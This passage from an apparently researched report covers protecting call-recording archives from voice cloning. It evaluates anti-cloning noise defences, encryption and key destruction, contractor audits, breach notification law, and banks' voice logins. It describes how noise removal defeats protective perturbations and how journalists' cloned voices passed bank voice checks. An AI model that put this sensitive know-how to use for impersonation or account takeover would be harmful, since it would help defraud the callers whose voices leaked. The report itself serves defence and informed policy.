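POP stopped FishSpeech completely but barely affected most of the other models. Testing it only on FishSpeech would have made it look like a complete solution. Since a thief can choose the model, the highest figure in each column matters most.

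SafeSpeech lowered acceptance more than POP or Enkidu on most models, but random noise did at least as well as SafeSpeech on about half of them. The comparison slightly favours the random noise because it was louder, at 6 decibels below the speech compared with 9.5 for SafeSpeech. Zhang and colleagues' tuned version of SafeSpeech was about 18 decibels below the speech, so listeners would find it less annoying than the one Jin and colleagues tested, but there is no reason to think it would block more clones.

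### When the thief cleans the audio first

All of these results are for a thief who feeds the protected recording straight into a cloning model. Fan and colleagues tested what happens when the thief first runs software to remove the noise, without knowing which defence added it. They took five sentences from each of 25 speakers, protected them with AntiFake and two other defences, and cloned the voices with up to six models. They kept only sentences whose clones passed at least one of two verification programs when the recording was unprotected, so almost all failures among those sentences are due to the noise or the cleaning.

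The table gives the share of clones accepted by each of the two programs.

| Defence | No cleaning | Best existing cleaning method | Fan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15% and 16% | 40% and 45% | 66% and 76% |
| AttackVC | 11% and 11% | 73% and 78% | 75% and 86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% and 4% | 66% and 71% | 72% and 83% |

VoiceGuard seemed the best defence before cleaning, but after cleaning it blocked fewer clones than AntiFake. AntiFake worked best against the older cleaning methods but lost most of its effect against the new one. Twenty listeners also judged that the clones sounded closer to the real speaker after cleaning.

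Fan and colleagues then tested one defence against one cloning model, with a defender who knew exactly how the thief would clean the audio and shaped the noise to survive it. One of the programs still accepted more than 80% of the clones. The defender of a real archive would know much less about how a thief would clean the audio.

*TTS-Guard* (2026), a paper mainly about proving who owns a speech model, similarly reports that AntiFake's protection rate fell from 97% to 41% after the same kind of cleaning.

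### Replies from the defenders

*SceneGuard* (Sang and Liu, 2025) adds audible background sound, such as a street or an airport, because noise that listeners can't hear is vulnerable to noise removal and compression. The speech stays intelligible, but the similarity of clones to the speaker falls by only 5.5%. A clone that would have scored 0.65 would score about 0.61, which is still roughly what two real recordings of one person score. Callers' kitchens and cars already add similar background noise to call recordings.

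Zhang and colleagues tried several cleaning methods on SafeSpeech. Similarity stayed below 0.3 in all of them, although noise-removal software cut the word error rate in the cloned speech from nearly 100% to 57%. Jin and colleagues also found that ordinary noise removal didn't restore clones to full quality. Neither group tested Fan and colleagues' method, so SafeSpeech may be more resistant than AntiFake, or it may not yet have been tested against a method that can defeat it.

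Xu's October 2026 paper cites *De-AntiFake* but tests only four simpler operations. Verification software still rejected more than 91% of the clones after each of them. These results are useful evidence about accidental damage, but little evidence about what a determined thief could do.

Another answer is that having to clean the audio at least makes the thief's work harder. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) argues this for noise added to anonymised speech. Most cleaning methods in the paper weakened the noise but also damaged the audio. One removed nearly all of the protection at moderate noise levels, but needed heavy computing. This would slow down somebody who wanted to process a whole archive, but would matter less to an impostor targeting one customer, who needs to clean only a few seconds of speech.

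### Telephone sound and MP3 files

Ordinary storage probably doesn't destroy the noise. When Zhang and colleagues compressed protected speech to MP3, the similarity of clones rose from 0.20 to 0.26, just over their threshold for a successful clone, but the cloned speech remained mostly unintelligible. Removing high frequencies had a similar effect. Xu reduced protected clips to 8,000 samples per second, the telephone rate, and then converted them back. Verification software rejected 96% of the clones made from these clips, compared with 99% without the conversion.

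However, these experiments all began with clean, wide-band speech. A recorded call has already lost everything above about 3,400 Hz, which leaves the algorithm less of the spectrum in which to hide the noise. MP3 compression could also weaken Xu's method, because the format saves space partly by discarding sounds that louder ones hide, and Xu hides some of the noise under louder sounds. Xu did not test MP3. A company considering any of these tools should test it on its own calls, in its own file format, with several recent cloning models.

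### What it would cost

Xu timed AntiFake and the new method on one data-centre graphics card, using recordings of single sentences. The time for SafeSpeech comes from Zhang and colleagues' own test. If a sentence lasts four seconds and a customer speaks for two minutes of a five-minute call, the company has 30 sentences per call to protect. The last column assumes a card rents for $2 an hour.

| Method | Computing time | Work to be done | One card would need | Rent |
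|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake, at its standard setting | 45 seconds a sentence | A million calls | 43 years | $760,000 |
| Xu's method | 2.2 seconds a sentence | A million calls | 2 years | $36,000 |
| SafeSpeech, one pattern per customer | 10.6 seconds a customer | 912,500 customers | 4 months | $5,000 |

The third row uses the customer numbers from the company in the deletion example. Zhang and colleagues generate one pattern for each speaker and reuse it. *FreeTalk* (2025) also proposes a reusable pattern because making a new one for every file is expensive. Either way, money is not the main obstacle for a large company. Xu's method would take about as long as anonymising the same calls with LiveAnon. However, Xu's times are for noise aimed at a single cloning model, and an archive would need noise that works against many.

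### Transcripts and evidence

Protective noise can interfere with the company's own software. When Jin and colleagues ran a speech recogniser on protected clips, it got 26% of words wrong with SafeSpeech and 18% with POP. At those rates, the transcript of a five-minute call of about 750 words would have about 60 more errors with SafeSpeech than with POP. A company could avoid the problem by transcribing each call before adding the noise.

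The effect on speaker comparison is harder to avoid. In Jin and colleagues' test, SafeSpeech's clips scored 0.62 for similarity to the recordings they came from. Investigators using software to check whether the same impostor rang twice would be comparing voices that the company had deliberately disguised from such software. The one clear advantage over an anonymised copy is that people can still recognise the speaker, and a supervisor can still hear that a customer was upset.

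Where a rule requires keeping the original recording, the noise can protect only a working copy. An anonymised working copy is safer because it doesn't contain the caller's voice for a thief to recover.

### The noise has to outlast the models

After a theft, a company can change its passwords, but it can't add better noise to the files the thief has already copied. A recording made in late 2023 under a five-year retention mandate, with the newest protection then available, would have to stay in the archive until late 2028. It would still have been there when Fan and colleagues published their results in 2025.

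Newer cloning models also seem to work better on protected audio, even when nobody removes the noise first. Jin and colleagues tested older and newer models from the same developers on clips protected with SafeSpeech. Acceptance rose from 47% for FishSpeech to 68% for Fish Audio S2, from 47% for MOSS-TTSD to 69% for MOSS-TTS v1.5, and from 54% for the older Higgs model to 86% for Higgs TTS 3. The comparison covers only three pairs, and the newer models are presumably better at cloning in general, but a thief would benefit whatever the reason for the increase.

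The company could renew the noise on its own files every year, but to do that properly it would have to keep the clean originals, which the noise was supposed to make unnecessary.

Most of the research assumes a situation different from a private call archive. Xu assumes that a person adds the noise before publishing recordings and that the thief can get only the published files. This would fit a company that puts sample calls or training videos online and wants to make its agents' voices harder to clone. For an archive that nobody outside should ever hear, a company has better options, starting with deletion.

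### Watermarks and the FTC's Voice Cloning Challenge

A watermark is a hidden pattern that special software can find later, and it isn't meant to stop cloning. Some watermarks are designed to carry over from the reference clip into the clone, so investigators can trace a fake voice to its source. *CloneShield* (2025) compared two watermarks, AudioSeal and Timbre Watermarking, with its own protective noise. The watermarks blocked no clones, while the noise blocked every clone from one model, YourTTS.

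Tracing would still be of some use for a call archive, because nobody can currently tell whether a fraudster's clone came from a leaked call. If the company gave each contractor's copies a different watermark, it might also be able to tell whose storage a leaked file came from. To trace a clone, though, an investigator would need a recording of the fraudulent call and the right detector, and the watermark would have to survive the cloning, the telephone line and any cleaning of the audio. It seems least likely to survive cloning by a model such as ZONOS2, which reduces the clip to a short list of numbers before generating speech.

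The two ideas are easy to confuse because the US Federal Trade Commission has used one name for both. Its *Voice Cloning Challenge Rules* invited proposals for products, policies or procedures to protect consumers from fraud and other misuse of cloned voices. The FTC's *Approaches to Address AI-enabled Voice Cloning* (2024) lists three points at which a proposal could intervene: preventing cloning or authenticating speech beforehand, detecting a clone during a call, and checking existing recordings afterwards.

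DeFake, from Ning Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis, was one of four winners of the FTC's Voice Cloning Challenge, announced on 8 April 2024. Zhang had also worked on AntiFake. DeFake adds distortions that make a voice harder to clone, so it is a protective perturbation, although the FTC described it as "a form of watermarking" and WashU used a similar phrase. A buyer who sees the word "watermark" on a product should therefore ask whether it is meant to block cloning or to trace clones.

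DeFake shared $35,000 with two other small entrants, AI Detect and OriginStory, according to Biometric Update's *Pindrop, Veridas raise biometric defenses against voice fraud*. The fourth winner was Pindrop, the company that checked callers for John Hancock. In describing DeFake, the FTC assumes that cloners generally collect speech from social media, where speakers can add the distortions before posting. A customer who calls a bank can't do this, because the bank makes the recording.

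## Protecting what must be kept, and acting after a leak

Some recordings, such as the British bank's share-dealing calls, have to stay in the archive unaltered. A company can encrypt these so that copies are useless without the key. If the companies in most of the published leaks had done this, strangers would have found only unreadable files. Encryption can't help customers whose voices have already leaked. They need banks and other organisations to stop accepting a voice as proof of who is calling.

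### Encryption and who controls the key

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. Amazon has encrypted new files in its cloud storage by default since January 2023, but with that setting the service unlocks a file for anyone who has permission to read it. If a company opens a folder to the public, strangers can play the recordings in it, so the default would not have helped Teletext Holidays or Bank of Cardiff. A company can keep its keys in a separate service with its own permissions, so that a stranger who finds an open folder can't unlock the files.

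Using a different key for each customer and month limits what one stolen key opens:

1. The recording system creates a random 32-byte key for one customer's calls in one month and encrypts those calls with it.
2. It encrypts that key with a master key for the month and stores the result in a table, away from the audio.
3. The key service holds the master key and never releases it. It only unlocks customer keys for users with permission.
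4. When a supervisor plays a call, the software has the customer's key unlocked and decrypts that one recording.

The company in the deletion example takes 3.65 million calls a year, so it needs at most that many customer keys a year, or about 117 megabytes. If the calls averaged five minutes, the audio would take up about 4.4 terabytes.

Encryption of this kind would have made Hello Gym's 1.6 million files and the Swedish health line's recordings useless to strangers. IMY found that the Swedish storage unit did not encrypt its connections either, so someone watching the network traffic could also have copied calls in transit.

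Encryption would probably not have stopped the attackers who reportedly got into the AI call-centre platform's management dashboard, because a dashboard that plays calls to staff must be able to decrypt them. Encryption also fails if the company stores the key with the files. Open V's folder held passwords and source code alongside the audio.

### Destroying the key

Once every copy of an encryption key is destroyed, nobody can read the recordings encrypted with it, including those in backups or on a contractor's disks. This also applies to files a thief has already copied, as long as the thief never got the key.

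The company erases one customer's calls by deleting that customer's keys from the table, and a whole month of calls by destroying the master key. Backups of the table can restore a deleted customer key, so the company should keep them for only a few days, though they no longer matter once the master key is destroyed.

Each key should cover only recordings with the same deletion date. If one key encrypts both a customer's share order and their lost-card call, the bank can't destroy the key until the share order expires. Monthly keys are also too broad for short retention periods. If calls must be kept for 30 days, the bank can't destroy January's key until 30 days after the month ends, so a call from 1 January lasts 60 days. Weekly keys would cut the excess to six days at most.

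A firm that accidentally loses the key to its recordings of share orders permanently loses recordings that the law requires it to keep. It therefore needs a second copy of the master key in another place, and a record of where both copies are so that it can destroy them on time. Destroying the keys does not remove any unencrypted copies of recordings that the firm made before it introduced encryption.

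### Names, logins and logs

A company can give audio files random names and keep the list that links them to customers in another system with its own login. This would have kept the telephone numbers out of 57,000 Swedish file names, but the callers also said their personal identity numbers, which speech recognition software can find in the recordings. Customers could type such numbers on the keypad while equipment masks the tones, as with card payments.

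MedHelp's staff had to log in twice to hear a call, but the storage unit itself required no login. The storage has to check every request, whichever application it comes from. The company can also limit how many calls each employee can open per day. With a limit of 50, someone with a supervisor's password would need about 115 years to copy the 2.1 million recordings in the deletion example. Fowler recommends giving staff access only for a limited time.

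Such limits would have hampered the Mobius employees who copied Deezer's data, or attackers like those who tricked an Odido employee into approving a login. The limits don't affect a stranger who reaches an open folder without using an employee's account.

Logs show what a thief took, though they don't prevent theft. MedHelp could say within days that outsiders had downloaded 55 files. The company should store logs in a separate system that an intruder in the archive can't edit, and keep them for longer than an exposure is likely to go unnoticed. Teletext Holidays left its recordings open for three years, so 90 days of logs would have shown little.

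### Scanning for open storage

Researchers found many of these archives with public search tools, which companies can use to find their own exposed recordings first. Shodan listed Broadvoice's open database three days after the exposure began, so companies have good reason to scan daily. The scan should cover the company's internet addresses, its cloud accounts and its contractors' servers. The most direct test is to try to open a known recording from an outside connection without logging in.

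A daily scan would probably have caught Hello Gym's database and Open V's folder. MedHelp would have missed the Swedish unit, because it didn't know the recordings were there. A scan also doesn't catch a thief who logs in with a stolen password.

### What to demand of a recording contractor

Article 28 of the GDPR allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security. Their contract must let the controller carry out audits, require its authorisation for subcontractors, and oblige the processor to delete or return the data at the end. MedHelp had a right to inspect and still missed the fault, so a company should test each promise:

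| Demand | How to check it |
|---|---|
| A signed list of every server that holds recordings, with the firm responsible for each | Make a test call, ask where every copy went, and compare the answer with the list |
| No access to storage without a login | Hire a tester to try the listed addresses from outside |
| The company controls the keys | Withdraw the key to a test call and ask the contractor to play it |
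| Complete access logs, sent to the company daily | Download a test file and look for the entry |
| No use of recordings for the contractor's own purposes | Check the logs for bulk copying and ask what each copy was for |
| Warning of a suspected leak within 24 hours | Ring the emergency number on a Saturday night |
| Deletion when the contract ends | Destroy the keys, then ask for a test call back |

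The signed list would have settled the Swedish companies' dispute over whose files were on the unit. It would also answer Open V's argument that an accessible folder does not show who controlled it.

A contractor doesn't need to be able to play the calls it records. With public-key encryption, the recorder locks each call with a key that can only lock, and the company keeps the key that unlocks it. The contractor then can't open finished recordings or train a model on them, but it also can't transcribe them or offer a listening service, which may be what the company is paying for. It still handles the live sound, so a dishonest contractor could make another copy.

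Security certificates are weaker evidence than these tests, since an auditor examines the systems the contractor presents. A small gym has little power to insist on tests, but it can choose a product that delivers recordings to its own storage, or turn recording off. A franchise's head office can require franchisees to name their recording suppliers. With that requirement, the fitness brand would have known that Hello Gym held its members' calls.

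### The first three days after a leak

The company should close the exposure but preserve the logs and an image of the disk before anyone cleans the server. Investigators then need to establish:

- when the exposure began and ended;
- which files outsiders opened, and from which addresses;
- how many people, rather than files, the recordings cover;
- whether names, numbers or health details came with the audio;
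- whether the intruder could also have reached the keys.

If a researcher or journalist found the archive, the company should ask what they copied and when they will delete it. If the logs don't go back far enough, it should assume someone copied everything. It also needs a public contact address and someone to read the messages, because Filialcoop's calls stayed exposed for at least six months after GroupSense's warning.

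Under Article 33, the controller must notify its data protection regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If a journalist reports a leak at 6 p.m. on Tuesday and the company confirms it at once, the deadline is 6 p.m. on Friday. The notification must describe the breach, the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences and the company's response. The company can send what it knows and add details later. If the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, the company doesn't have to notify the regulator, but it must still document the breach.

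A processor must notify the controller of a breach without undue delay. After the 1177 leak, IMY received notifications from several organisations, although only MedHelp, as the controller, had to notify it. IMY inferred that the companies were unsure who was responsible. The contract should settle in advance who reports a breach.

The threshold for telling customers is higher, as Article 34 requires it only when the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them. In judging that risk, the company should consider both voice cloning and what callers said. Recordings linked to names usually meet the threshold if strangers could play them and the logs can't rule out copying. If the logs show that the only access was by one researcher who opened three files, the company has a much better argument for telling only the people in those files.

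The company does not have to tell customers if encryption made the recordings unintelligible to whoever took them. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead. An announcement suits an archive like 1177's, where many files had no telephone number.

### Whether American breach laws cover a voice

Every US state requires companies to tell people about certain data breaches, but the theft of plain voice recordings usually doesn't trigger these laws. They generally require notice when someone obtains a person's name together with a listed item, such as a social security number, or a bank account number with its access code. California and Illinois also list biometric data, but define it as data generated by measuring or analysing the body and used to authenticate someone. New York's list includes voiceprints. The theft of a voice-login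 database could therefore require notice, while the theft of the same customers' call recordings, without voiceprints, probably would not.

What callers say can still trigger these laws. If a caller reads out a full card number and its security code, the recording contains a listed item. California and Illinois also list medical information. For a clinic's calls, the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, requires notice when identifiable health information in any form is breached, normally within 60 days. But a gym member who left only a name, a phone number and a question about opening hours would probably have no right to a notice in most states.

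### What to tell customers

A notice about a voice leak needs more than the standard advice to change passwords and watch bank statements. The company should tell customers plainly that someone could use the recordings to imitate them, and give the dates of their calls and the details they mentioned. If it doesn't know whether anyone copied the files, it should say so, because a report of "no evidence of misuse" means little if the company has no logs.

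The notice should also include steps that reduce the risk:

- Customers should ask their bank and other organisations to switch off voice login and remove their voiceprints.
- Families can agree on a codeword for urgent calls, as Fowler has done with relatives and close associates.
- Anyone who gets an unexpected request for money should hang up and ring back on a number they already had, even if the caller knows about a past conversation.
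- Customers should replace any password or security answer that they spoke in a call.

Criminals may use the leak as a pretext to call customers, so the company should tell customers what its staff will never ask for. Employees need a notice too, since their voices fill more of the archive than any customer's. Hello Gym's recordings included gym employees' passwords, which could be changed at once.

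### Voice logins that accepted clones

A customer who enrols again after a leak gives the bank a new voiceprint of the same voice, so a clone made from the leaked recordings will probably match it too. Journalists have shown that a cloned voice can pass a bank's voice check.

Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* describes a reporter's 2023 test of Lloyds Bank, using a free voice that the cloning company ElevenLabs generated from about five minutes of reading aloud. Lloyds's system rejected several attempts before the reporter had ElevenLabs generate a longer passage, which made the rhythm more natural. The system also asked for a date of birth, and the reporter could then see the account's balance and recent transactions.

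That year a Guardian Australia journalist used four minutes of speech to get into their own account at Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, according to Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*. Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* reports that 3.8 million people had used voiceprints for Centrelink and more than 7.1 million for the Australian tax office.

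In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* (2024), the BBC's Vahl described getting into accounts at Santander and Halifax with a voice clone made from a radio interview. The clone worked when played through studio speakers and later through an ordinary iPad at a kitchen table. Both calls came from Vahl's registered phone number, so a criminal would have needed to steal the phone or perhaps fake its number, which Vahl did not try.

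These were a few tests on the journalists' own accounts, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it works. They also used better audio than a telephone recording. However, an archive could supply other things the attack required, such as a date of birth. It may even include a recording of the customer saying the login phrase, because some systems record callers while they talk to the automated menu. A thief could then replay the phrase without cloning the voice. A company that uses voice login should stop recording during the check.

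### Who has dropped voice login

The companies known to have left voice biometrics are mostly suppliers. AWS ended support for Voice ID on 20 May 2026, and Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* reports that it had taken no new customers for a year before that. *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that Google removed its Speaker ID product from its website in 2025. The consultant Matt Smallman told Mitchell that both products lacked the detection of synthetic speech that large banks need, and that the growing risk to the companies' reputations made it easier for them to leave. Voice login was also a marginal business for both companies.

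Most of the organisations that journalists tested seem to have kept voice login. Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* still invited customers to enrol in November 2026, and Santander's *Telephone Banking* still advertised voice login in 2025, after the BBC's test. Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*, updated on 9 November 2026, describes the Centrelink system as able to detect impostors and recordings. Centrelink also keeps a customer's enrolment recording after deleting the voiceprint, so anyone who stole that recording would have the login phrase in the customer's own voice.

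HSBC still offered *Voice ID* and Wells Fargo still offered *Voice Verification* in 2026. New Zealand's tax office requires voice ID for some of its self-service options, according to Inland Revenue's *Verifying your identity*. In 2024, after the Lloyds and Centrelink tests, Bank of Ireland announced plans to add voice login.

Microsoft has also added voice authentication to its call-centre product. *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026), a notice of 12 August, gave 15 September as the start date, but a second notice a day later instead announced a public preview from 31 August. Companies can combine the voice check with one-time passwords and security questions, but the passwords are optional. Microsoft already owned Nuance, which had 80% to 90% of the market when Microsoft bought it in 2022, so the feature may reflect a change of product more than a new view of voice authentication.

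### The case for keeping it

Santander, Halifax and Lloyds all said that voice login is safer than the security questions it replaces. HSBC UK (2021) credited its system with stopping almost £249 million of attempted telephone fraud in a year. That was before voice cloning became cheap, but most impostors may still be people using their own voices, and the software is good at rejecting them. Lloyds told Vice in 2023 that it had seen no synthetic-voice fraud against its customers. Vice concluded that most customers were probably better off with voice login while such fraud was rare.

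It may no longer be so rare. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024, and that about one banking call in 750 was flagged as potentially fraudulent. A flagged call isn't necessarily fraud, and a twentyfold rise can start from a very small number. Still, Lloyds's 2023 reassurance is now out of date.

Suppliers have responded with clone detection. *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop are adding checks that continue throughout a call. Continuous checks are better than a single check at login because a clone has to go undetected for longer. But in laboratory tests, detectors have done badly against some of the most lifelike cloning models, so a bank should not rely on a detector alone.

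Comparing voice authentication with security questions doesn't help after a leak, because the recordings may give a thief both the customer's voice and the answers. A second factor is better if a call archive can't contain it. A prompt in the bank's app, or a passkey, which is a secret stored on the customer's device, would still protect the account. OpenAI advised companies in 2024 to phase out voice-based authentication.

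New Zealand's tax office has evidence that second factors help protect accounts, though it comes from website logins rather than telephone calls. Inland Revenue's *Two-Step Verification Helps Contain Cyber Attack* describes more than 500,000 malicious login attempts in one month. The attackers got into about 300 accounts that had no second factor, but a second factor blocked them from as many as 900 others where they had entered the correct password.

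Passkeys are a safer second factor than codes sent by text message, because an impostor can't persuade a customer to read one out. Microsoft (2026) recommends passkeys for its Entra login service, and from February 2027 will no longer itself provide the text messages and phone calls that confirm a login there. Customers without a smartphone could use a card reader, or the bank could ring them back on a landline number it has held for some time.

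A bank that wants to keep its voice software can limit it to flagging suspicious callers. If a caller sounds nothing like the customer, or matches a known fraudster, staff can ask for more proof of identity. A match with the customer's voice should not unlock anything. This keeps much of the protection against human impostors, though the bank still has to store voiceprints and, in Europe, will usually need the customer's explicit consent.
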